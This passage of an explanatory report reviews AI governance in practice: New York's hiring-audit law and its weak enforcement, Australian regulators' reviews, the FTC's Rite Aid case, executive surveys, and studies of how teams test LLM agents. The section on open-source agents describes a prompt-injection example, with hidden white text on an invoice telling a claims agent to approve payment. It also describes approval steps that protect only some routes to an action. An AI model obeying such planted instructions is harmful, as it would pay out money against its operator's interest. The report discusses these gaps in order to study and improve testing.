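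Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the published ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/140 and their ratio about 0.64. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 85/140 and the ratio about 1.21. With this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

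The yearly audits that the law requires also did not show whether the tools had changed. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a shift in the ratios came from a change in the tool or in the applicants. Some companies posted the new audit at the same web address, which erased the earlier one. Although the law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, 86% of the audits omitted it.

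### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and relies mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

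The 17 findings were potential violations that nobody had fully investigated, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. They cannot be used to estimate a violation rate for New York employers in general, because the review covered only companies that had published something. Those 32 companies were probably among the more conscientious employers.

Complaints were unlikely to bring many violations to light. Applicants seldom know that software ranked their applications, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking. Those who suspected a violation would have struggled to report it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its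 own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. While it relies on complaints, its lack of evidence is weak support for its view that most employers comply. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits the law requires and benefits if employers expect it too.

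### Inside Australian financial firms

A regulator can demand internal documents, so it can learn far more than a student searching the web. *Beware the gap* (2024) describes a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. It covered 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and were live or in development in December 2023. ASIC asked the firms for details of their AI, read policies and risk assessments, and met 12 of the firms. ASIC chose firms it thought likely to use AI, so the results do not represent the industry. The review did not test whether any model harmed customers.

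About half of the 23 firms had updated their risk policies for AI. Twelve had policies that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and ten had policies on telling customers about AI. Most monitored their models, but a few tested only before and during launch and then waited for something to trigger a review. Firms often monitored business results and gave little attention to harm to customers. Very few raised the risk of biased outputs unprompted. At two firms, controls clearly lagged behind the use of AI. Fourteen planned to use more AI, and only one of those appeared to have strengthened its controls first.

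One firm used a model built on an outside vendor's platform to predict whether borrowers would default. The firm could refuse a loan or offer less based on the model's score. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee said the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the vendor's platform. The report described incomplete documentation and no proper monitoring, and called the model a "black box". The firm kept using the model for several more months after the report before switching to a simpler one. The record in this case is unusually candid.

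Changes by vendors also caused problems. When a vendor recalibrated the scores of one firm's credit model, the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and kept no record of the effect. Another firm noticed odd scores during its weekly monitoring, traced the cause and checked whether any customers had been harmed. Third parties had developed the models behind 30% of all uses, including every model at four firms. One firm could not name the technique behind some of its models because vendors would disclose little beyond marketing material.

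Two firms had policies that an outsider would have counted as good practice, but neither applied its policy to every model it was meant to cover. One required staff to enter every model in a central register, but discovered while answering ASIC's questions that some were missing. The other had introduced a rule on considering disclosure to customers, but had not applied it to a claims model already in use.

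A second regulator found similar weaknesses two years later. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of the largest firms in late 2025. All were adopting AI, and some were already using or trying it for claims triage and loan applications. According to APRA (2026), most recognised that existing standards applied to AI, but few had applied them in practice. APRA found weak monitoring after release, weak change management and little in contracts about suppliers' model updates. Few firms had continuous checks for drift or bias. APRA gives no counts, so it is unclear whether matters had improved since ASIC's review. APRA's letter threatened enforcement against firms that fail to control these risks but announced no case.

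### Rite Aid and untested facial recognition

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid without relying on any AI-specific law. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid had used facial recognition in some shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other wrongdoing. Staff who received an alert might follow a customer, order them to leave or call the police. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy, before or after deployment, and did not enforce the image-quality standards the system needed.

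Rite Aid's first vendor stated in its contract that it did not promise the product was accurate, and Rite Aid deployed it without asking whether anyone had tested it, according to the FTC. The system produced thousands of false matches and flagged some people at dozens of shops across the country. The FTC found that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Even a small local test that used staff photographs and counted wrong matches would probably have exposed the problem.

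Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so no court ruled on the allegations. The company said it had used the technology in only a small group of shops and had stopped before the investigation began, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC relied on its general power over unfair practices, under which a failure to test can be unlawful if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid. That power applies whether or not a system meets a definition such as "high-risk" or "automated employment decision tool". But the FTC usually uses it after people have been hurt. It acted more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, and it may never act against a company whose untested product happens to work.

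### Objections on cost and vagueness

Businesses object that such rules cost too much for what they achieve. Some New York employers stopped using hiring tools altogether, even though the city was barely enforcing its law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools may have helped applicants if the tools were biased, but it did harm if they were fairer than human recruiters. There is no way to tell under the law, because employers do not have to measure the bias of their human recruiters.

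Disclosure rules also hurt honest companies most. An employer that publishes a poor audit result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one that declares itself exempt publishes nothing. Lawmakers could protect companies from lawsuits based on audits they publish, which would encourage disclosure but also shield some employers whose tools do discriminate.

Several groups have found the rules vague. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the US government to clarify how its guidance on models applies to AI and to match the requirements to the risk. Six months later the government issued more flexible guidance that excluded generative AI. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators’ guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers now had to settle these matters themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability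 and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that New York City's rules similarly leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Regulators reply that detailed rules would fit few companies well. ASIC, for example, says no single approach suits every firm because obligations depend on a business's size and complexity. Precise thresholds also give companies an incentive to adjust their measurements until they pass. Businesses are partly responsible for the vagueness of the rules. Earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped shape New York's definition of a covered tool.

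Vagueness about who is covered does more damage than vagueness about how well a system must perform, because a company with a loosely worded duty to test still has to produce a test that others can criticise, while one that can quietly exempt itself produces nothing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend some remedies that would cost little because they require no extra testing: a central public register, version numbers and a ban on overwriting old audits.

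*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Deng and colleagues urge lawmakers to write rules that companies can carry out, and to prioritize real accountability over completed procedures. They also suggest that the prospect of regulation can push companies to build up the staff and skills for responsible AI work before any law applies. If they are right, delaying the EU's duties by 16 months reduces the pressure on companies to start preparing, even though it gives them more time.

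## What do companies say about themselves in surveys and reports?

Regulators and researchers have looked closely at only a few hundred companies, so the broadest figures come from what companies report about themselves. Most are from surveys of executives, usually run or paid for by firms that sell advice or software for managing AI, and others are from researchers who read companies' public documents. The share of companies with an AI policy is 98% in one survey and 43% in another, and the share that monitor their AI ranges from 6% to 48%. Much of this variation depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

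### Policies and shortcuts

EY (2026), one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, surveyed senior AI executives and released the results in September 2026. Neely's (2026) *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, an adviser's summary, gives the main figures. A year earlier, Gradient Flow, which publishes an AI newsletter, ran a survey sponsored by Pacific AI, a company that sells AI governance tools. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy* reports a survey by PEX Network, a group for business transformation professionals. All three surveys asked about policies.

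| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2026 | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| Gradient Flow, 2025 | 316 people whose organisations were at least assessing generative AI | A policy on permitted and forbidden uses of AI | 75% |
| PEX Network, in AI, Data & Analytics Network | More than 200 professionals | An AI governance policy already in place | 43% |

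Company size probably explains part of the spread. In Gradient Flow's survey, 77% of companies with over 5,000 employees had a policy, compared with 55% of those with 500 or fewer. The wording also matters, because a policy on permitted uses might bar staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot but not cover testing at all.

The EY executives' answers about practice were less reassuring. Neely reports that 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, 36% had had an AI incident with material negative effects, and 47% said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes the 47% as decision-makers who know that their organisation bypassed its processes to deploy AI faster. Neither wording distinguishes companies that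 did this once from those that do it routinely. Executives who didn't know about a bypass would have answered no. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample, the true figure could be from about 40% to 54%.

Neely also reports that 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment, so they were probably not just a formality. The figure doesn't show what share of AI systems are faulty, because a company that found one problem in fifty reviews could count as much as one that found fifty, and companies may send their riskiest projects for review. Neely doesn't say how many companies held reviews or how serious the problems were. EY also has a commercial interest in the result, because its technology-risk and assurance businesses sell this kind of work. Jackson and McLain (2026) present the survey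 for the firm in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, and McLain holds senior posts in those businesses.

An earlier EY poll seems to conflict with the 98%. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight. *The velocity paradox* reports that the respondents were 500 US technology leaders. Both figures could be true, since a company can have a policy that half its departments ignore. But the accuracy of the 52% depends on whether leaders knew about projects that nobody had asked them to approve.

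### Two very different figures for monitoring

In Gradient Flow's survey, 48% of respondents said their organisation monitored its live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Only 30% of organisations in the survey had put generative AI into production, so some of the 48% were presumably thinking of older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection, and many of the other 52% may have had no live systems to monitor.

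The answers also don't show how much monitoring took place. Gradient Flow warns that yes-or-no answers to similar questions, on training and incident plans, don't show depth. Its write-up also gives two different figures for monitoring at small companies, 9% in the key findings and 29% in the conclusion. Only about 110 respondents came from small companies, so these figures would represent roughly 10 and 30 people.

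The figure is far lower under a stricter definition of monitoring. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Only 6% said they had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their AI agents, according to results released in December 2026 and reported in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). If the home insurer watched its claims assistant closely but ignored nine other agents, it could truthfully tell Gradient Flow that it monitors its AI, but it would not be in EY's 6%. The two figures therefore don't show that monitoring declined between 2025 and 2026.

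EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) also links these controls to financial benefits. But the same executives reported both the controls and the savings, and 6% of the sample is only about 105 organisations. The link could arise because optimistic respondents overstated both, or because well-run companies tend to do well at both.

### The maturity survey of 2024

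*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports an older academic survey of 1,000 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of at least about $500 million. A team from Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture ran the survey in February and March 2024. They published the full questions and scoring, so readers can see how the results were produced. The results are now out of date because companies have widely adopted AI agents only since the survey.

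Reuel and colleagues gave each company two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score covers areas such as risk management, training and board support. For example, a company got 0 points for monitoring if it had no process, 50 if it was still introducing a central plan, and 100 if it had a fully working system that continually looked for new risks. The operational score covers specific safeguards, such as measures to reduce bias or resist attacks. A company got 100 points for a safeguard if it had put it fully into operation, and 0 otherwise. To reach the top level, a company needed an average of at least 87.5. Nine per cent of companies reached it on the organisational score, 0.8% reached it on the operational score, and none reached it on both.

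Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. A company halfway through introducing every safeguard would score about 50 for organisation and 0 for operation. The survey also asked companies only about safeguards against risks they had called relevant, so a company that named fewer risks had fewer safeguards to introduce. The average operational score, about 35, is more informative than the 0.8%. It means that companies, on average, reported having fully introduced only about a third of the safeguards that the survey listed for their risks.

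In the same survey, 88% of organisations thought that the developers of generative models, not the users, were responsible for reducing the risks. For a product like the claims assistant, leaving this to the developers would mean that much of the testing was not done.

### What companies publish

Researchers who read public documents don't depend on an executive's memory, but they have to decide how to interpret what a company leaves out. The largest study of this kind is the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs in partnership with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Their report *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies. The Foundation took more companies from sectors where it judged AI riskier for workers and human rights, and ranked companies within each sector by market value and number of employees. It aimed for about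 60% from developed markets and let investors nominate companies. The sample therefore represents large companies that matter to investors rather than businesses in general.

A language model filled in a questionnaire for each company from its annual reports, policies and web pages, but only where the text gave explicit evidence. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. Where documents were incomplete or ambiguous, the answer was "insufficient information", so that missing information would not count as proof that a company did nothing. The Foundation left out a few companies because it found too little about them, which slightly biases the sample toward companies that publish more.

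About 44% of the companies, or 1,300, had published an AI strategy. Of these, 76% showed no evidence of a policy for evaluating the quality of the data used to train AI. The other 310 or so, which did show evidence of one, make up roughly a tenth of the whole sample. Companies that showed no evidence may still check their data, since few have much reason to publish an internal rule about data quality. Those that only buy finished AI products may have no training data to check.

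People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the findings. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* says that three-quarters of companies showed no evidence of such policies, without mentioning that the figure covers only companies with a strategy. The original report also found that 72% of companies "do not report" any assessment of AI's impact. *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, by Fowler, the Foundation's own director of responsible business, says instead that 72% conduct none, though it does note that companies may have policies to protect workers without publishing them.

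*New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026), a smaller analysis from the same initiative, covers 1,000 companies, 48% of which disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Among companies with a strategy, 76% reported oversight by management (a different measure from the earlier 76%), but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. The 41% may be too low, since outsiders cannot see policies posted on internal websites. The change from 48% in this sample to 44% in the larger one does not show that companies are abandoning their strategies, because the samples differ.

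### Who answers and who pays

Executives often answer survey questions about work that engineers do. In Gradient Flow's survey, 13% of respondents did not know whether their organisation mainly developed AI, deployed it or did both, compared with 4% of technical leaders, such as engineering managers and chief technology officers. Technical leaders also reported more monitoring than respondents as a whole (55% against 48%), but were less likely than other staff to say their organisation had a process for following new regulations (62% against 73%). Technical leaders and other respondents mostly worked at different companies, so some of these gaps may reflect real differences between the companies.

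In a survey, EY (2025) asked senior executives to choose suitable controls for five AI risks. On average, 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%. EY decided which answers were correct, and the questions may have been hard. Still, executives who cannot identify the right control are poorly placed to report whether it is working at their company. Surveys of engineers avoid this problem because engineers build and test the systems.

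Survey sponsors can influence a result without falsifying anything, because they choose the standard. EY's 2025 survey of 975 executives in 21 countries found that only a third of companies had the protocols to meet every part of EY's own responsible AI framework, so a company that lacked one part would fail. Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, asked nearly 1,000 US business leaders in early 2026 whether their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. It reports that 78% lacked "full confidence", a group that would include anyone who was fairly confident. Similarly, 85% of the technology leaders in EY's 2026 poll put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting, which few sensible managers would require for every email-drafting tool.

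Respondents want their companies to look responsible, whereas sponsors gain when companies look unprepared. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out. Reuel and colleagues list the respondents' bias as a weakness of their survey, along with the fact that people interested in the subject were probably more willing to take part.

### Which results to trust

Comparing answers within one survey is safer than relying on a single percentage, because the same people answered both questions and probably flattered their companies on both. In Gradient Flow's survey, 75% had a policy, 54% had a plan for responding to AI incidents, 48% monitored live systems and 16% had tools for reporting incidents. Nearly all the executives in EY's survey had a policy, but about a quarter could not detect unauthorised agents. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind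 board-level enthusiasm* reports that, in Grant Thornton's survey, three in four boards had approved major AI investments, but only 52% had set clear expectations for governing AI.

It is therefore believable that companies are more likely to have written policies than to do continuing work such as monitoring, especially since the regulators ASIC and APRA, which do not sell advice, found the same weakness in Australian firms. This gap is also to be expected, because one person can write a policy in a week but monitoring takes staff time every month. The size of the gap is unclear because it changes with the wording of the survey questions.

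Large companies also appear more likely than small ones to have someone responsible for AI governance and a plan for incidents, although the evidence comes mainly from one survey. In Gradient Flow's sample, 62% of large companies had a person or office responsible for AI governance, compared with 36% of small ones. Incident plans were in place at 51% of large companies and 36% of small ones.

There is also reasonable evidence that some companies skip their own procedures to save time. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% of respondents named prioritizing speed as an obstacle to governance, making it the most common answer. Among technical leaders, the share was 56%. These admissions, like EY's 47%, are more credible than claims of good practice because they are unflattering, but an executive who wants a bigger governance budget also has a reason to make them.

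None of the headline percentages is a reliable estimate for companies in general. The 98% describes large US public companies, and the 48% includes organisations that may have had nothing to monitor. The 6% and the 0.8% depend on strict definitions. The 92% is based on an unstated number of companies that held reviews, and the 76% is based on what companies chose to publish. None of these figures measures how many companies test a system before release, or how many test cases they use.

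## How do teams test products built on language models?

The surveys of executives mostly cover policies and controls. Engineers can describe the tests themselves, and they mostly describe people judging outputs, often without a fixed test set. Anyone can read and run the tests in open-source products. These include many ordinary software tests but few that simulate attacks, and they miss much of the code that acts on a model's output.

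### People do most of the checking

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the makers of 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Among those who answered a question on evaluation methods, 74% had experts, operators or users judge the outputs, 52% used a second language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules.

The paper's summary says that 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the data don't establish this. Only 31 people answered the question, and they could choose several methods. Of these, 23 reported using human checks, but their answers don't show how much they relied on them. Even in a random sample of this size, the true share using human checks could be between about 55% and 88%. The figure also combines teams that had experts score answers during development with teams that had an engineer approve each action of a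 live agent. Approval can prevent harm, but it gives a team little warning of how the next version will behave.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed test set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare the results. The other five built their own test sets, one from scratch and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Test sets were hard to make. In regulated fields without public data, teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. Another team's product differed so much from client to client that no single test set would work for all of them. Testing was easier for teams whose agents write code, because they could compile the code and run its tests.

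Only 39% of those surveyed had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the insurer's assistant gets 94% of claims right, it is more accurate than handlers who get 90% right but less accurate than handlers who get 97% right. The comparison can be difficult, though. One team's agent had replaced a mix of human work and older software in a human resources department, so there was no single system to measure it against.

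All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge also used human review. The judge rated its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the doubtful ones, and some teams also checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

### Vibe checks and other practices

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who described ten practices. Four are ways of running an evaluation, three are about designing one, and three are the office work around it.

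| Practice | Example | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting user feedback | Thumbs up or down inside the product | 17 |
| Working with experts | Lawyers check legal answers | 15 |
| Turning impressions into criteria | "Engaging" becomes the quality of a storyline | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | One score that managers can follow | 14 |
| Running automated tests | A model checks answers against retrieved documents | 13 |
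| Agreeing on what to measure | A workshop on what the team means by quality | 13 |
| Vibe checks | Trying to provoke errors by hand | 12 |
| Building reusable tools | An internal test platform | 11 |
| Arguing for evaluation | Making the case for a budget | 10 |
| Documenting methods | A shared library of prompts | 6 |

A vibe check is often the first step towards more formal testing. A researcher at an educational company noted what felt wrong in generated stories and turned these reactions into written criteria. A language model then applied the criteria, but the researcher made the final decision. A data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement used first impressions to decide what to look for. Users then rated a spreadsheet of answers generated under different prompts and settings. Other teams didn't move past the vibe check. One engineer couldn't find a good method and said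 the team ended up with "just some sort of vibe, feeling".

A practitioner in legal research said a thumbs-down from a user was of little use because it didn't show which of several specific problems the answer had. Some teams therefore added a menu of likely complaints.

Several interviewees consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a full public benchmark suite to evaluate a live product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose. Only three of the 19 used a language model to judge outputs, compared with half in Pan and colleagues' survey later that year. The practice may have spread, but the two samples are too small and too different to show it.

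*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports interviews with five more practitioners, whose test sets were often informal but carefully chosen. Makers of a tool that turns questions into database queries sorted their test cases into easy, medium and hard. Testers gave banking chatbots nonsense and off-topic requests because real customers "try anything". Some business clients had their own forbidden subjects, such as competitors. One practitioner spent two months adjusting prompts until "we just had to settle", which suggests that the team had no set standard for when the prompts were good enough.

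### When a low score does not lead to a repair

Seventeen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had evaluation results but couldn't turn them into improvements, often because their teams couldn't tell which part of the product had failed. The researchers call this problem the "results-actionability gap".

Suppose the claims assistant wrongly tells a customer with an old contract that the policy excludes flood damage. There are at least three possible causes:

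- **Retrieval:** the harness fetched the current contract instead of the old one.
- **Prompt:** the harness fetched the right contract, but the system prompt tells the model to follow the standard terms whenever a clause is unclear.
- **Model:** the contract and the prompt were both fine, but the model misread a double negative in the exclusion clause.

The customer gets the same wrong answer whether the fault is in the contract the harness fetched, the instruction or the model. An engineer can first check the log to see which contract the harness fetched. If it was the wrong one, the engineer can supply the right one by hand and see whether the answer changes. If the answer is still wrong, the engineer can rewrite the instruction and then try another model. This is manageable for one claim, but a score of 90% on 300 claims leaves 30 failures, which may have different causes.

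Faults can also come from several parts acting together. One data scientist described failures caused by "the combination of these six things", and the team had to develop separate tests to find the source. If each of six components had just two settings, there would be 64 combinations. Detecting a three-point difference between any two combinations could take about a thousand test cases for each, so a team can't realistically try them all.

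In some cases nobody acted on the results. One interviewee said that when teams found problems late in development, the response was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Another sometimes found it easier to start the whole product over.

The 17 interviewees did not all have the same problem. The team that had no plan for a groundedness score of 0.5 had not decided what score would be unacceptable, and better diagnosis would not have settled that. Van der Maden and colleagues' suggestions, based on teams that seemed to manage better, include writing down, while designing each component, how it is likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust. They also suggest changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers did not test whether they improve products. Changing one thing at a time can also miss a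 repair that needs two changes at once.

### Microsoft teams and start-ups

Large companies with their own testing tools have many of the same difficulties. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and received 332 survey responses, 182 of them about products built on language models. About 77% of respondents said testing relied on laborious manual work. About 66% said evaluations using language models were unreliable and often had to be repeated to establish whether a failure was real. About 47% said teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 36% said teams lacked proper or consistent evaluation.

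Ten of the 26 interviewees described bugs that had reached live products. One feature, for example, sometimes output its entire command. Teams also struggled to decide what counted as a bug, which one interviewee said had been the hardest question.

Van der Maden and colleagues appear to misreport two of these figures. They write that the Microsoft teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original table, both numbers appear to be shares of respondents who reported a problem. If so, 36.3% said proper evaluation was missing, and the study did not measure how much effort went into manual testing.

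The survey went to 12,878 people and fewer than 3% replied, so people with strong complaints may be overrepresented. It also dates from 2024, before most companies were using agents. Even then, Nahar and colleagues found that many teams had adopted language models to judge outputs and combined several kinds of metric, and some had automated tests of the whole product.

Start-ups had less testing in place. Lu and colleagues, who built AlphaEval, also surveyed 27 AI product companies around the start of 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria. Nine relied only on someone inspecting a small set of model answers by hand. Three had structured test sets with automated scoring, and six fed A/B test results back into development. Developers did the testing as a side task at 19 companies, and three companies left it entirely to users after release.

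The survey asked companies how confident they were, after each change of model or prompt, that the new version was better. Seventeen of the 27 (63%) had low confidence, two had none and seven were highly confident. The published results pair each answer with a reason, and the reason given for low confidence is "lacking reliable evaluation mechanisms". If respondents saw the same wording, a company that had good tests but still had doubts had no suitable answer to choose. All 27 companies were affiliated with one start-up accelerator, and only 54% of those invited replied. The 63% is therefore weak evidence about AI companies in general, although it fits the accounts from larger firms.

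### What 157 open-source agents contain

Source code avoids some of the problems of memory and self-presentation. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agents on the code-sharing site GitHub as they stood in May 2026. The researchers sorted what they found into four layers, which are easiest to see in the claims assistant:

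- **Execution surfaces** are the places where an agent can act, such as the payment tool and the customer database.
- **Safeguards** limit those actions, as the 500-euro cap does.
- **Testing artifacts** are the tests and evaluations stored with the code.
- **Risk scenarios** are routes by which a model's decision or an outsider's text could reach something sensitive.

Ordinary software tests appeared in 87% of the projects. About 61% had tests related to security or safety, and 50% had evaluations, benchmarks or similar checks of the agent's behaviour. But only eight projects, or 5%, had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an instruction in white text on a repair invoice to approve the claim in full.

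Some projects without such tests had little need for them, because their agents read no outside material that could trigger a risky action. The lack of tests is more serious in the 45 projects where Dai and colleagues traced a route from untrusted text to an action. They report that 98% of projects with such a route had no matching test, which would be 44 of the 45.

Boundary tests, which check that an agent cannot do something forbidden, were more common than attack tests but still patchy. About 40% of projects had no security or safety tests. Most agents could reach the same powerful action by several routes, and 93% of those agents had an approval step somewhere, but a step on one route doesn't necessarily protect the others. For example, an agent might ask permission before deleting files when a person is using it but delete them without asking when a scheduled script starts it. Dai and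 colleagues found that 78% of projects had a route of this general kind that needed review, though they did not confirm that any of these routes was vulnerable.

The study recorded whether a test or safeguard existed, but not how well it worked. Its categories can also make a project look less careful than it is. The study counts Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, among the projects without tests for attacks through untrusted text, but the project's tests do check that the agent cannot visit blocked websites and that passwords do not appear in the page content it reads. Both protections would limit the damage if an attack succeeded.

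### How much of the code the tests reach

Having tests does not mean that a product is thoroughly tested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly ten popular open-source agents were tested. It focused on the harness code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a requested action, checks it and carries it out.

Line coverage is the share of lines of code that run during the tests. Suppose the claims harness pays claims of up to 500 euros and sends larger ones to a handler. A test with a 100-euro claim runs the line that pays but not the line that calls the handler, so line coverage is incomplete until a second test uses a claim above 500 euros.

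Tests with full coverage can still miss faults, because a test can run a faulty line and still pass. The mutation score measures how well the tests detect errors. A tool makes many small, deliberate errors in the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each one. The score is the share of these errors that make at least one test fail. In the example, the tool might change "at most 500" to "less than 500". Tests with claims of 100 and 900 euros would still pass, and only a test with a claim of exactly 500 euros would detect the error.

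| Agent | Main use | Line coverage of code that depends on model output | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General tasks | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 45% | 24% |
| Browser Use | Operating a web browser | 28% | 25% |
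| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Research | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 4% |
| **Average** | | **44%** | **34%** |

On average, the tests caught about a third of the deliberate errors. Some 38% of the errors were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the error. Xiong and colleagues used HarnessTester, a test generator they built, to show that these gaps can hide real faults. The mutation score doesn't mean that two thirds of real bugs escape, however, because small artificial errors differ from the mistakes programmers make. The measurements also leave out manual trials and benchmark runs, so a team that tested only by hand would score zero.

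The number of tests does not explain the differences. Kimi Code has 595 tests by the researchers' count and OpenHands has 2,646, although their codebases are of similar size. All ten projects use mocks, scripted stand-ins that return a chosen reply in place of the real model. Kimi Code's developers also built reusable tools that produce realistic replies and sequences of interaction, which makes it easier to test code that runs several steps after the model's answer. OpenClaw has many mocks, but they are less organised, so its developers have to rebuild much of the setup for each new test.

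Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 decision points, places where the code's path depends on something that came from the model. The tests tried every outcome at 26% of them, only some outcomes at 25%, and never reached the other 50%. Code that handles requests to use a tool was tested more thoroughly than average, probably because such requests have a fixed format that is easy to imitate. For code that recovers from errors, the tests tried every outcome at only 18% of the decision points. The claims assistant would run such code if the payment system stopped responding halfway through a payment, and a mistake in it could result in a customer being paid twice.

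### Is informal testing a failure?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks and other personal judgements are "necessary adaptations" to language models, and that they may remain necessary however good the metrics become. Users can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is, and familiar metrics often miss what matters to them. In one session with a voice system, the engineers saw a response as a bug but the user was delighted with it, so an automated test written by those engineers would have marked the response as a failure.

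This is a good argument for using human judges, but it doesn't justify an informal procedure. The designer who scored characters in a spreadsheet made subjective judgements about the same kind of prompt each time, so a colleague could have repeated the exercise after an update. The builder of the claims assistant could similarly ask two handlers to rate refusal letters from the old and new versions without telling them which is which. That test would have fixed inputs, a record and a comparison, even though no formula can measure tact. If the builder instead tried forty claims by hand and found nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be about 7%.

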